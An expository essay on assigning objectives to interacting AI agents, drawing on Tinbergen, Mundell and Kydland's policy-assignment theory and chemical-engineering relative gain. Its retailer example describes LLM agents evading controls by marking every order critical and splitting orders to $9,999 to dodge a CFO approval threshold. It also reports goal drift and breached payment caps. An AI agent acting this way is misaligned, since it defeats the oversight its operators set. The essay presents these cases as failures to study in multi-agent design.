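# Assigning objectives to specialized AI agents whose actions affect each other's targets

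## The problem: several agents, several targets, and effects that cross

Organisations that automate their work with artificial intelligence often run several specialised agents side by side. An agent here is any decision-maker with a goal and its own levers. It may be an AI system built on a language model, a control program in a chemical plant, or a public authority such as a central bank. The designer is whoever assigns the goals and levers. The designer's job is simple if each agent's actions affect only the results that agent is responsible for. Usually they also affect results that another agent is responsible for, and then a division of goals that looks sensible can work badly.

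Economists studied this problem in the 1950s and 1960s for treasuries and central banks, each of which controlled one policy lever in a shared economy. They worked out how many levers a given set of goals requires and how to divide the goals so that separate authorities can reach them. No published study appears to have tested their rule for dividing goals on AI agents, so applying it to such agents relies on an analogy that holds only under certain conditions.

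### A retailer with two agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes a hypothetical retailer with two agents built on large language models. One manages inventory and tries to maximise the fill rate, which is high when the products customers order are in stock. The other manages cash flow and tries to minimise the money tied up in unsold stock.

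A product occasionally sells out, so the inventory agent raises its reorder quantities until the firm holds three months of buffer stock. Much of that stock moves slowly and ties up cash, so the cash agent delays purchase orders. The inventory agent detects the delays and marks every order as critical, which forces immediate processing. The cash agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000, so the inventory agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

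The firm gets no bulk discount on small orders. Stock runs out unpredictably when the delays succeed and piles up when the priority orders get through, and profitability collapses. Reid and colleagues add that both agents still achieve their own performance metrics. That can only be true on average, since every stockout lowers the fill rate, but neither agent malfunctions, and a single organisation configured them both. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) measured a case of the same kind, in which customer-service agents that each stayed within a local payment limit broke the company's shared cap in 47 of 60 simulated runs.

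### The effect matrix

In economists' terms, an instrument is a quantity that an agent can set directly. The inventory agent's instrument is the volume of orders, and the cash agent's is the tightness of the approval procedure. A target is a measured outcome that someone wants to bring to a given value, called the target value. The retailer's targets are availability and tied-up cash. An agent's objective is what the designer tells or trains it to achieve. It may be one target or a weighted set of them, and the retailer gave each agent only one.

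A spillover is the effect of one agent's instrument on another agent's target. The effect matrix is a table of how far each target moves when each instrument moves by one unit, and it includes both spillovers and intended effects. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | One unit more orders | One unit tighter approval |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | +4 | −2 |
| Tied-up cash | +3 | −5 |

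The +3 and the −2 are the spillovers. Suppose the management wants availability to rise by 2 and tied-up cash to fall by 4. Write *x* for the change in orders and *z* for the change in approval:

4*x* − 2*z* = 2
3*x* − 5*z* = −4

The first equation gives *z* = 2*x* − 1. Substituting that into the second gives −7*x* + 5 = −4, so *x* is 9/7 (about 1.286) and *z* is 11/7 (about 1.571). The firm should order more and tighten approval at the same time. Their effects on availability partly cancel, because the extra orders raise it by about 5.1 and the tighter approval lowers it by about 3.1.

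An agent that calculates only for its own target will get this wrong. The inventory agent needs to raise availability by 2, and each unit of orders adds 4, so it raises orders by 0.5. The cash agent needs to change tied-up cash by −4, and each unit of tightening changes it by −5, so it tightens approval by 0.8. Together, these changes raise availability by only 0.4 and reduce tied-up cash by only 2.5. Both agents miss their targets and will adjust again. Whether these corrections bring the system closer to the target values or drive it further away depends on how instruments, and therefore agents, are paired with targets. One answer to the pairing question is Robert Mundell's relative-effect rule, which says that each instrument should serve the target on which it has relatively the most influence.

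The problem is hard when each agent's actions affect the other's target. If both spillovers in the table were zero, each agent could ignore the other. If only the −2 were zero, the agents could act in sequence. The inventory agent would raise orders by 0.5, then the cash agent would observe the extra 1.5 of tied-up cash and tighten approval by 1.1, and both targets would be met in one pass.

### How many instruments a set of targets needs

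*Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (Tinbergen, 1952) starts from the desired results and solves for the policy, whereas an ordinary economic model takes the policy as known and solves for the results. The policy instruments become the unknowns in a system of equations, so reaching a number of independent targets takes at least as many independent instruments. With too few instruments, the policy is in general inconsistent, because no setting satisfies every equation. With more than enough, it is indeterminate, and the policy-maker can add another target.

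The retailer has two instruments but three targets: availability, cash position and bulk discounts. No agent's objective included the discounts. A designer who solves the two equations above gets the desired availability and cash position, but must accept whatever effect those settings have on the discounts.

The instruments must also be linearly independent, as Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) explain in *The theory of economic policy*, since otherwise they may be "sufficient in number but unable to generate separate effects". Suppose that tighter approval only cancelled orders. One unit of it would then move availability by −4 and cash by −3, the exact reverse of one unit of orders. Every combination of the two levers would move availability and cash in the same direction, in the ratio 4 to 3, so no combination could raise one and lower the other.

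This is a real concern for the retailer, because delaying an order and placing a smaller one are similar acts. The invented figures of −2 and −5 are based on the assumption that the approval procedure applies mostly to expensive, slow-moving goods and not to the ones that sell out. If it applied to goods almost indiscriminately, with effects of −4 and −3.1, a solution would exist mathematically, but it would require increasing orders by 55.5 units and approval by 55 units. No firm would try that, and a small error in any of the four numbers would make the solution fail.

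James Tobin made the same complaint about real economic policy. The two standard instruments for managing demand are the government's budget and monetary policy, and the two usual targets are full employment and stable prices. In *On the theory of macroeconomic policy*, Tobin (1990) argued that the two instruments are collinear for these targets, apart from small, temporary effects through exchange rates, and so cannot achieve both. The mix of the two does affect how national output divides between investment and consumption, so instruments that are redundant for one pair of targets can still be independent for another.

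The counting rule requires the whole set of instruments to be large and varied enough for the whole set of targets. It does not require each instrument to serve only one target, though people sometimes read it that way. In the worked example, both instruments move both targets, and the solution uses all four effects. A subsidy for organic farming may likewise improve both water quality and wildlife. A designer may have good reasons to give each agent a single target, but that is a decision about responsibility, not a mathematical requirement.

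### When there are too few instruments

Often the count comes out short and nobody can add a lever. Henri Theil, also Dutch, dealt with this by giving up fixed targets. The policy-maker states how much each deviation from a target value matters and then makes the weighted total as small as possible. A formula that adds up weighted deviations in this way is a loss function. Suppose the retailer could adjust only its orders. Squaring the deviations, with weights *a* and *b*, gives

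*L* = *a*(4*x* − 2)² + *b*(3*x* + 4)²

With equal weights, the best choice is to cut orders by 0.16, which lowers availability by 0.64 and tied-up cash by 0.48. Both results are far from what management asked for. If availability counts four times as much as cash, the best choice is to raise orders by 0.27, which raises availability by 1.10 and tied-up cash by 0.82. The weights therefore determine whether to raise or cut orders, as well as by how much. A problem like this one always has a solution, but it is a compromise, and its quality depends on whether the weights reflect the organisation's actual priorities.

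Theil (1960), in *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*, wrote the general problem as *y* = *Rx* + *s*, where *x* is the vector of instruments, *y* is the vector of outcomes, *R* is the matrix of the instruments' effects on the outcomes, and *s* is everything else that affects the outcomes. The policy-maker has a quadratic preference function over both *x* and *y*, so using an instrument can itself be penalized. Theil derived the best setting of the instruments and the loss from missing it. The loss is quadratic in the error, so doubling an error in the same direction quadruples the loss.

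Theil's policy-maker sets all the instruments. An agent that controls only one of them must also predict the other agents' settings, which become part of its *s*. Acocella and colleagues note that Theil saw uncertainty about variables controlled by other decision-makers as one of the main difficulties that Tinbergen's theory had left open.

### Why designers divide goals at all

A central optimiser would avoid much of this. It would use the full effect matrix and one loss function for the whole firm, including bulk discounts. It would also set orders and approval together, so there would be no delays to evade and no $9,999 purchases. If such an optimiser were cheap and well informed, a designer would have little reason to split up the goals.

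In practice, knowledge and data are held in different places. Reid and colleagues observe that business units tend to automate their own domains independently, replacing existing processes one by one, and later find that their agents must interact. For example, when someone joins the company, a personnel agent needs an IT agent to grant access and a finance agent to set up the payroll. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives technical reasons for spreading a task over several agents, including specialised tools and training, and the limited amount of text a language model can attend to at once.

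Permissions and accountability are also reasons to use several agents instead of one central optimiser. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that imitates a company with 11 agents in six departments. An agent cannot query another department's data, and the server rejects calls that lack the right identity token. The design copies real companies, which keep personnel files away from engineers and want to know who approved a payment. A central optimiser would need access to everything, and it would be harder to trace a bad result to the part of its reasoning at fault.

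The central calculation also takes more work as the system grows. Two instruments and two targets give four effects to estimate, but twenty of each give four hundred, and someone must keep the estimates current. A designer who divides the goals among the agents hopes that each agent will need only its own row of the table of effects, or even a single entry.

Dividing work among agents can itself reduce performance, and the effect varies widely by task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of agent team over 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budget equal. A single agent keeps the whole history of a task in one memory, whereas a team must compress it into messages. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than the single agent, on financial analysis that splits naturally into parts, to 70% worse,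 on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. The agents in these teams shared a common task, so the figures measure the effect of dividing work and exclude any further loss from agents pursuing different goals.

### What must hold for the economics to apply

The results of Tinbergen, Theil and Mundell are about systems of equations. They apply to AI agents to the extent that the agents and their surroundings behave like those equations, and this could fail in three places.

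The effects must be measurable. Economists found them hard to measure. The Dutch model that Theil examined had 27 equations, and the changes it predicted averaged about 70% of the changes that occurred. Theil also reports an analysis by J. Lips and D. B. J. Schouten, who fed in the true values of outside factors such as import prices and got substantially better forecasts, which suggests that the effect matrix was more accurate than the forecasts of those outside factors. A company should find measurement easier than a finance ministry does, because it can hold one agent's lever still, move the other's by a unit and record what happens, first in simulation and then in a small part of the business. Where the estimates stay rough, it can follow Tobin's advice to policy-makers and spread the effort over several instruments, as an investor spreads a portfolio.

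The effect matrix must also stay fairly steady, which seems the most doubtful of the three conditions. In economics, Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people anticipate a policy and change their behaviour, so estimates made under an old policy no longer hold under a new one. Acocella and colleagues write that the classical theory assumes the policymaker faces "a system that does not react to his policies". The retailer's system does react. The approval threshold slows purchases only until the inventory agent starts splitting its orders, after which the −2 and the −5 are almost useless as estimates. Reid and colleagues warn that agents which keep adapting to one another can suddenly break a stable pattern, and that a new version of the underlying model can do so too. They recommend retesting any agent after an update. If the agents adapt slowly compared with their ordinary adjustments, a designer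 can re-estimate the matrix from time to time, but if they adapt quickly, the designer needs game theory, which models each agent's response to the others.

Finally, the agents must pursue the goals that the designer assigned. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language-model agents to maximise profit from a simulated stock portfolio, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, drifted from its goal. But when newer models took over a portfolio and its accompanying conversation from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the variants. These models date from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, an organisation that replaces an agent will often pass the old one's records to its successor,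 roughly as in the experiment.

By contrast, the retailer's agents always pursued their goals, but the inventory agent did so by splitting orders, an action missing from the effect matrix. Order splitting is in effect a third instrument, which the designer did not intend to give it. To use the economists' results, one has to know what each agent can do as well as what it is supposed to achieve.

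## Interest rates and budgets in Mundell's model: a pairing that converges and one that does not

Tinbergen's counting rule determines whether a set of targets has a solution, but not whether separate agents, each correcting its own target, will reach it. In *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, Mundell (1962) worked this out for a country with two instruments and two targets, and found that one pairing of instruments with targets leads to the solution and the other leads away from it. Boughton (2003), in *On the Origins of the Fleming-Mundell Model*, traces the idea to a 1960 article, where Mundell called it the "principle of effective market classification".

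### The country and its two targets

The country keeps its exchange rate fixed and does not restrict trade. One of its targets is full employment, which it reaches when demand for its output equals what it can produce with everyone at work. Excess demand causes inflation, and a shortfall causes unemployment. The other target is a balance of payments of zero, defined here as the trade surplus minus the net flow of capital abroad. During a deficit, the central bank has to sell foreign reserves to defend the exchange rate, which it cannot do forever.

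The two instruments are the interest rate and the government's budget surplus. In Mundell's text, a single government sets both but adjusts each in response to only one target. The result is the same as if a central bank and a treasury acted separately, and the model is easier to follow with two agents in mind.

A higher interest rate discourages spending, which lowers employment and imports. Lower imports improve the balance of payments. A larger budget surplus, whether from higher taxes or lower government spending, has the same effects. The only difference is that a higher interest rate also attracts capital from abroad or keeps domestic capital at home. Mundell takes exports and foreign governments' policies as given, so his argument depends entirely on this difference in capital flows.

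### A payments deficit at full employment

Suppose a country has full employment but a payments deficit, and the treasury is responsible for payments and the central bank for employment. The treasury raises the budget surplus until the deficit is gone. This reduces spending and employment, so the central bank cuts the interest rate until full employment returns. Total spending is now back where it started, so imports and the trade balance are too. But the interest rate is lower than before, so more capital leaves the country, and the payments deficit is larger than it was at the start. The treasury raises the surplus again, the central bank cuts the rate again, and the deficit grows with every round.

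The pairing that converges assigns the balance of payments to the central bank and employment to the treasury. The central bank raises the interest rate until the payments deficit disappears. The higher rate threatens to cause unemployment, so the treasury reduces the budget surplus until full employment returns. Spending and the trade balance are then back where they started, as in the other pairing, but the interest rate is higher, so less capital leaves the country. The remaining deficit is smaller than the original one, and each further round shrinks it again.

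The country needs a higher interest rate and a smaller budget surplus. Under the first division of responsibilities, both agents move their instruments in the wrong direction, though each has a sound reason for doing so. Mundell has them act in turn to simplify the explanation, and notes that the outcome is the same if they act simultaneously.

A country with inflation and a payments surplus has the opposite problems to one with unemployment and a deficit, and the same pairing works there. In the other two combinations, a bad pairing can look harmless for some time because the agents move in the same direction under either pairing. Both tighten when there is inflation and a payments deficit, and both loosen when there is unemployment and a payments surplus. Mundell warns that poor information about where the solution lies could push such a country into one of the situations where the pairing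 matters.

### The relative-effect rule

Mundell explains the result by comparing the ratio of each instrument's effect on employment to its effect on the balance of payments. The instrument with the higher ratio should serve employment, and the other the balance of payments. The budget has the higher ratio because the interest rate also affects the balance of payments through capital flows.

In English, Mundell recommends pairing policies with the objectives on which they have "the most influence", which a reader could take to mean that each instrument should serve whichever target it moves furthest. In the French and Spanish summaries of the same paper, the wording is relative influence. The distinction matters because both instruments may move the same target furthest, and one of them still has to serve the other target.

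Mundell admits an exception, "remote in practice but possible in theory". If the interest rate mainly affects spending on home-produced goods, the budget mainly affects spending on imports, and capital hardly responds to interest rates, then the budget has the relatively stronger effect on payments and the pairing should be reversed. (Mundell's footnote has imports as the goods that respond to the interest rate. This looks like a slip, since it would strengthen the original pairing, and the formal condition at the end of the footnote agrees with the version given here.) Under that condition, the original pairing applies only to countries where the ratio of the budget's effect on payments to its effect on demand is smaller than the same ratio for the interest rate.

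Whether the country has two usable instruments also depends on how freely capital moves. If capital did not respond to interest rates, both instruments would affect payments only through spending on imports. Their effects would then be collinear, and no pairing could reach both targets. At the other extreme, capital moves so freely that the country's interest rate cannot differ from the rate abroad. Mundell (1968), in *Capital Mobility and Stabilization Policy under Fixed and Flexible Exchange Rates*, an essay first published in 1963, shows that monetary policy then has no lasting effect on employment as long as the exchange rate is fixed. If the central bank buys securities to push the rate down, capital flows out, the bank must sell reserves to hold the exchange rate, and it ends up with more securities and fewer reserves. Mundell thought Zurich, Amsterdam and Brussels were already close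 to this condition. The 1962 pairing therefore applies between these two extremes.

An instrument's name or traditional purpose is a poor guide to which target it should serve. Boughton reports that in the 1960 article, whether interest rates should serve domestic balance or the balance of payments depends on whether the exchange rate floats or is fixed. Korkman (1980), in *Exchange Rate Policy, Employment and External Balance*, a thesis published by the Bank of Finland, uses a simple model of a small country that has unemployment and can set both its exchange rate and its interest rate. If people spend more of each extra unit of income on imports than they save, the relative-effect rule assigns the exchange rate to employment and the interest rate to the balance of payments, the reverse of what most people would choose. This is because a devaluation then raises output so much that the additional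 imports use up most of the gain in payments.

A government that knew all the effects could solve for both instruments at once, as in the retailer example, and would not need a pairing. According to *The Assignment Problem and the Speed of Adjustment* (1979), Mundell's fundamental problem was how to reach both targets when the economy's structural parameters are unknown. With a pairing, each agent needs to know only which way its instrument moves its own target, and the designer needs to know only which of two ratios is larger.

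Mundell notes in a footnote that a government can use this information without pairing instruments with targets. Unemployment with a payments deficit means the interest rate is too low and the budget surplus too high. Inflation with a payments surplus means the reverse. For the other two combinations, the government cannot tell from the symptoms alone which way to move each instrument. It would also need some idea of how large the gaps and the instruments' effects are.

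### The four effects in numbers

*Decentralized Stabilization Policies* (Kydland, 1976) provides numbers for testing both pairings. Kydland used a small model of the American economy, adjusted to roughly fit 1963, when the dollar's exchange rate was fixed. The model comes from *On the Controllability of Decentralized Macroeconomic Systems* (McFadden, 1969), which studies economies where several institutions share control, each with limited information about the state of the system and the behaviour of the others.

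Kydland's instruments are the interest rate *r*, in percent, and the government's deficit *D*, in billions of dollars a year. Mundell used the budget surplus, so the sign of the fiscal instrument is reversed. The targets are the balance of payments *B* and output *Y*, also in billions a year. Saving *S*, imports *M*, investment *I* and net capital outflow *K* behave as follows, where the subscript −1 marks last year's value:

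*S* = 0.5*Y* − 0.25*Y*₋₁ − 40
*M* = 0.091*Y* + 0.3*M*₋₁ − 31.5
*I* = 0.12*Y* − 1.75*r* − 2*r*₋₁ + 47
*K* = −0.76*r* + 13.7

Exports *E* are constant. National accounting requires that *E* − *M* = *S* − *I* − *D*, and the balance of payments is *B* = *E* − *M* − *K*.

To find the immediate effects of the two instruments, set the lags aside by holding all of last year's values constant. Writing Δ for a change, the accounting equation becomes

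−0.091Δ*Y* = 0.5Δ*Y* − 0.12Δ*Y* + 1.75Δ*r* − Δ*D*

Collecting the terms in Δ*Y* gives 0.471Δ*Y* = Δ*D* − 1.75Δ*r*. Dividing by 0.471 gives the effects on output, and substituting them into Δ*B* = −0.091Δ*Y* + 0.76Δ*r* gives the effects on payments. The results match Kydland's multipliers:

| | Interest rate up 1 point | Deficit up $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of payments *B* | +1.098 | −0.193 |
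| Output *Y* | −3.716 | +2.123 |

As Mundell's argument requires, a higher interest rate improves the balance of payments and lowers output, while a larger budget deficit worsens the balance of payments and raises output.

Both instruments move output by more dollars than they move payments, so assigning each to the target it moves most would leave payments without an instrument. Comparing the ratios of these effects avoids this problem. For every $1 billion by which each instrument moves payments, the interest rate moves output by about $3.4 billion and the deficit moves it by $11 billion. Because the deficit has the larger relative effect on output, it should be assigned to output and the interest rate to payments.

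The next table shows Mundell's two paths with these numbers. The country starts at full employment with a payments deficit of $2 billion. In each round, the agent responsible for payments closes its gap completely, and then the other agent closes its own. The example still leaves out lags.

| | Interest rate serves payments, deficit serves output | Deficit serves payments, interest rate serves output |
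|---|---|---|
| Round 1: change in *r* | +1.82 | −5.92 |
| Round 1: change in *D* | +3.19 | −10.36 |
| Payments deficit after round 1 | 0.62 | 6.50 |
| Payments deficit after round 2 | 0.19 | 21.1 |
| Payments deficit after round 3 | 0.06 | 68.7 |

The solution is to raise the interest rate by 2.63 points and the government's deficit by $4.6 billion. The pairing in the left-hand column makes most of that change in its first round. The swapped pairing starts by lowering both. The interest rate in 1963 was about 8% in Kydland's data, so the central bank could make the first cut of 5.9 points, but not the 19-point cut required in the second round.

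### The stability test

The table relies on particular steps and a particular starting point. A general test needs neither. Let *b* and *y* be the gaps between the two targets and their target values, and measure *r* and *D* from the settings that would close both gaps. Then

*b* = 1.098*r* − 0.193*D*
*y* = −3.716*r* + 2.123*D*

Assume that each agent moves its instrument at a speed proportional to its own gap, as economists usually did in this literature. The central bank raises the interest rate when payments are in deficit, at a speed set by a positive number α. The treasury raises its deficit when output is too low, at a speed set by β:

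d*r*/d*t* = −α*b* = −1.098α*r* + 0.193α*D*
d*D*/d*t* = −β*y* = 3.716β*r* − 2.123β*D*

The four coefficients on the right form the adjustment matrix. A system of this kind is stable if the matrix has a negative trace and a positive determinant. The trace is the sum of the two diagonal entries, −(1.098α + 2.123β), which is always negative. The determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two:

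(1.098 × 2.123 − 0.193 × 3.716)αβ = 1.614αβ

This is always positive, so the pairing is stable however fast or slow either agent is.

Under the swapped pairing, the central bank raises the interest rate when output is too high, and the treasury raises its deficit when payments are in surplus:

d*r*/d*t* = α*y* = −3.716α*r* + 2.123α*D*
d*D*/d*t* = β*b* = 1.098β*r* − 0.193β*D*

The trace is still negative, but the determinant is now −1.614αβ. A negative determinant means that some disturbances grow exponentially. No choice of speeds can change its sign, so slowing one agent down only delays the divergence.

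Both diagonal entries of the swapped matrix are negative, so each agent would stabilize its own target if the other's instrument stayed fixed. The central bank can control output with the interest rate, and the treasury can control payments with the deficit, though it needs large changes to do so. A designer who tested each agent alone would find that both worked, because the fault appears only when they run together.

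The determinant, 1.614, is the response of capital flows to the interest rate (0.76) times the deficit's effect on output (2.123). Both instruments also affect payments through imports, but these effects cancel in the determinant because they are in the same proportion to each instrument's effect on output. If capital flows did not respond to the interest rate, the determinant would be zero, which is Mundell's case of collinear instruments.

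The same test shows that the retailer had paired its agents correctly, because the product of the intended effects in its effect matrix is 20 in absolute size and the product of the spillovers is 6. Every two rounds of simultaneous corrections reduce the gaps to 30% of their previous size. In the variant where approval applies to goods almost indiscriminately, two rounds would reduce them only to 97%. The pairing would still be stable, but the agents would take a very long time to reach their targets. The retailer's collapse therefore came from the changes in what the agents could do, such as order splitting, and not from the assignment of targets.

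Korkman gives the general form of the test for two instruments, in which the relative-effect rule guarantees a positive determinant. Mundell expected that breaking the rule would lead to either instability or "a cyclical approach to equilibrium", and the signs of the four effects determine which occurs. The wrong pairing diverges if each agent's correction forces the other to correct further, as in Kydland's economy and at the retailer. If one of the four effects had the opposite sign, small and continuous adjustments would reach the solution under either pairing, but the agents might circle it first.

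The test also assumes that adjustment is gradual. An agent that acts only at intervals can overcorrect, and then even the right pairing may fail. In Kydland's economy, a treasury that added $1 billion to its deficit for every $1 billion of missing output would raise output by $2.1 billion for each billion missing. Output would overshoot the target by more than the original gap, and the error would grow with each adjustment. With more than two agents, comparing ratios in pairs does not guarantee stability.

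### What lags do to the rule

Kydland's equations contain several lags, so a permanent policy change takes time to have its full effect. After all the lags, raising the interest rate by one point improves payments by 2.6 and lowers output by 14.4, while raising the deficit by a billion worsens payments by 0.5 and raises output by 3.8. The relative-effect rule still gives the same pairing, but by a smaller margin. The product of the spillovers is 71% of the product of the intended effects, compared with 31% for the immediate effects.

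In other cases, the short-run and long-run effects may favour different pairings. Korkman added a slowly adjusting variable that affects both targets, and found that pairing by short-run effects is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability. Pairing by long-run effects works better, but it can also fail if an instrument first moves its target in the wrong direction. A devaluation, for example, may lower employment at first and raise it later. An authority that uses the exchange rate to support employment would see the initial fall, conclude that it had not devalued enough, and devalue again.

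The main objection to Mundell's pairing also concerns timing. Enders and Lapan explain in *Portfolio Balance and the Assignment Problem in an Interdependent World* that Mundell assumed a higher interest rate attracts a continuing flow of capital. In later theory, investors choose how much of each asset to hold, so when the interest rate rises, they move part of their wealth into the country once and then the flow stops. In Kydland's model, the 0.76 would then fade over time, as would the determinant, and in the long run the interest rate would have no advantage over the budget in controlling payments. The country might even be worse off than before because, as Korkman notes, it must keep paying interest to the foreigners who moved their money in. Mundell had considered this adjustment of holdings in a footnote, and thought it would affect the size of the necessary policy changes but not the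 conclusions.

This objection is specific to international finance, but the underlying problem is general. A designer who measures the effect matrix over a week may find effects that disappear or change sign within a quarter. Measurements need to run long enough to show the lasting effects, and agents should not react fully to results that have not settled.

### Agents that care about both targets

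Kydland mainly wanted to replace the assumption that each authority looks at a single target and follows a mechanical rule. He argues that real policymakers care about several targets, that political pressures make them weigh those targets differently, and that neither authority would ignore what the other is doing. The paper therefore models the two authorities as players in a game, each minimising its own loss function over many years with a discount factor of 0.95 a year.

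The American central bank, the Federal Reserve, puts relatively more weight on the balance of payments, and the fiscal authority puts relatively more on output. Their losses in each year are

*L*(central bank) = 10*B*² + 0.01(*Y* − 580)² + 1.7(*r* − *r*₋₁)² + 0.02(*D* − *D*₋₁)²
*L*(treasury) = 0.5*B*² + 0.02(*Y* − 580)² + 0.3(*r* − *r*₋₁)² + 0.1(*D* − *D*₋₁)²

Both agents want a payments balance of zero and output of $580 billion, and they differ only in how much weight they give each target. The last two terms penalise changes in the instruments, so both prefer gradual policy. The simulations start near actual 1963 conditions, with *B* at −2, *Y* at 551, *r* at 8 and *D* at 9. At that point, payments account for 40 of the 48.4 units that the central bank loses from missed targets, while output accounts for 16.8 of the treasury's 18.8. Both functions weight *B* more heavily than *Y*, but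 the treasury's main concern is output because the output gap is so much wider.

Each agent chooses a decision rule, a formula that sets its instrument according to the previous year's state of the economy. Kydland looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of rules where neither agent would gain by changing only its own. He calculates the rules backwards from the final year, over a horizon long enough (about 20 years) that adding another year barely affects the first year's rules.

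Under a rule, unlike a plan fixed in advance, each agent knows that its action today will change next year's economy and that the other agent will respond to that change. A central bank that raises the interest rate, for example, can expect a larger budget deficit later and allow for it. An agent that follows Mundell's pairing makes no such forecast and corrects its own target only after the spillover has moved it.

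Kydland also solved a version in which the treasury leads, announcing its decision first and knowing how the central bank will react. He thought this was closer to how American policy worked. Both agents did slightly better than in the simultaneous version, and the treasury's total loss fell by about 3.5%. Yet output, the treasury's main concern, was further from its target in every year. The treasury gained because it could change the deficit by less each year. A leader with a loss function may therefore use its advantage to make smaller policy changes instead of getting closer to its target.

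To compare this with Mundell's unstable case, Kydland swapped the weights on the two targets. The central bank now had weights of 0.5 on payments and 0.02 on output, and the treasury had 10 and 0.01. Each agent kept its original penalties for changing its instruments. The corresponding swap makes the economy diverge in Mundell's framework, but in the game payments and output still approached their target values, though significantly more slowly than before.

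The likely reason is that both agents' objectives include both targets. A central bank that mostly wants higher output still does worse by its own objective when the balance of payments worsens, so it stops cutting the interest rate before the deficit grows out of control. It can also foresee that the treasury would respond to the cut. Under pure pairing, each agent puts zero weight on the other target. Kydland compared only these two sets of weights, so his results do not show how small the weight on the other target could become before stability was lost.

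The swap still makes output less stable when random shocks keep disturbing the economy. Kydland calculated how much each target would vary in the long run, in units of the variance of the shocks. The variance of output is 1.261 with the original weights and 2.817 with the swapped weights, so output strays about 50% further from its target value in a typical year. The variance of payments hardly changes, from 0.252 to 0.254, because almost all of it comes from the current year's shock, which neither agent can foresee and whose variance Kydland set at 0.25. The swap does not make the government's deficit any steadier in return.

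For a designer, this suggests that giving each agent some weight on the other's target can prevent the worst outcome of a bad pairing, but a good pairing still performs better. Sharing targets this way also requires the agents to know much more. Each of Mundell's agents needs to know only the direction of one effect, while Kydland's need to know all the equations of the economy and the rule the other agent follows. McFadden's institutions had too little information to calculate such an equilibrium, and so do most agents inside a company. Economists have since developed richer games between treasuries and central banks, but in this one each agent must first find out how the other behaves.

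### Whether the agents' rules settle

Kydland regarded this as the more interesting kind of stability, and devised a second test for it. The central bank first assumes that the treasury's rule is to keep the deficit where it is, and works out its own best rule. The treasury then works out its best reply. The central bank replaces its assumption with the treasury's new rule and revises its own rule in response, and so on. The test also allows each agent to move its expectation only part of the way towards the other's latest rule, but Kydland reports results for complete revision in every round.

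With the original weights, the rules settle quickly. The central bank's coefficient on last year's balance of payments, for example, starts at −0.150 and reaches −0.2265 in the fifth round, within about 0.1% of its equilibrium value of −0.2268. The negative sign means that the central bank raises the interest rate after a payments deficit, as Mundell would recommend. With the swapped weights, the same coefficient starts near zero, rises to 0.072 in the third round, and then falls slowly. In the fifth round it is 0.058, still 9% above its equilibrium value of 0.054. A poor division of goals thus makes it harder for the agents to learn about each other and slows the economy's recovery.

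These are two numerical examples, and Kydland had no proof that the equilibrium was unique or that the rules would always converge to it. His model is a linear-quadratic game, in which the equations of the system are linear and the players' losses are quadratic. Researchers often use these games to study learning algorithms because their equilibria are comparatively well understood. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019) shows that players are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium when each repeatedly adjusts its rule a little in the direction that reduces its own loss, a common way of training AI agents. These games may also have more than one Nash equilibrium.

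*Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) shows that its learning algorithm converges if, roughly, revising the players' rules always brings them closer to the equilibrium. When the equilibrium is unique but revisions push nearby rules away from it, the players' rules keep oscillating. When there are several stable equilibria, the players may reach one or oscillate. Two AI agents that learn while they work can therefore keep disturbing each other even in an economy that would be stable if both stopped learning and used their equilibrium rules. Kydland's first test, which checks whether the targets settle under fixed rules, would not detect this.

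## A distillation column: pairing rules for many controllers

Chemical engineers face the pairing problem whenever several controllers run one plant, and some of their tests work for any number of controllers. A standard small example is the column Wood and Berry modelled in 1973, which separates methanol from water. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises and condenses at the top, and part of the condensed liquid, the reflux, flows back down. The targets are a high methanol content in the top product and a low methanol content in the bottom product. One controller sets the reflux flow and another sets the steam flow.

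The table shows the column's steady-state effects, taken from *Comparative Studies on Decentralized Multiloop PID Controller Design Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2013). Each figure is the lasting change in methanol content, in percentage points, when a flow increases by one pound per minute.

| | Reflux up by 1 | Steam up by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Methanol in top product | +12.8 | −18.9 |
| Methanol in bottom product | +6.6 | −19.4 |

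More reflux raises the methanol content of both products, and more steam lowers both. Steam has the larger effect on each target, so effect size alone does not determine the pairing. Engineers normally use reflux to control the top product and steam to control the bottom. The delays also favour this pairing, because reflux affects the top after one minute and the bottom only after seven, while steam affects both after three minutes.

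### Relative gain

In 1966, Edgar Bristol proposed a measure called the relative gain. It is an instrument's effect on a target when all other instruments stay fixed, divided by its effect when the other controllers hold their own targets constant.

With steam fixed, one more pound of reflux raises the top by 12.8. The extra reflux would also raise the bottom by 6.6, so a steam controller holding the bottom constant adds 6.6/19.4 = 0.34 pounds of steam, which lowers the top by 6.43. The top then rises by only 6.37, and the relative gain is 12.8/6.37, or about 2.0.

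In the swapped pairing, steam controls the top and reflux controls the bottom. With reflux fixed, one more pound of steam lowers the top by 18.9. But a reflux controller holding the bottom constant must respond by adding 2.94 pounds of reflux, which raises the top by 37.6. The net effect of the extra steam is then to raise the top by 18.7, so the relative gain is −1.0. A steam controller that works well alone would push the top the wrong way once the reflux controller was running.

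*Multivariable Control of Distillation, Part 2*, an article in the trade magazine Control Global, explains how to read the values. A value of 1 means that there is no interaction or that it runs in only one direction. As values rise above 1, the other controller increasingly cancels the instrument's effect, while at values near 0 it amplifies the effect. Engineers must avoid negative values. The most promising values are between 0.5 and 10.

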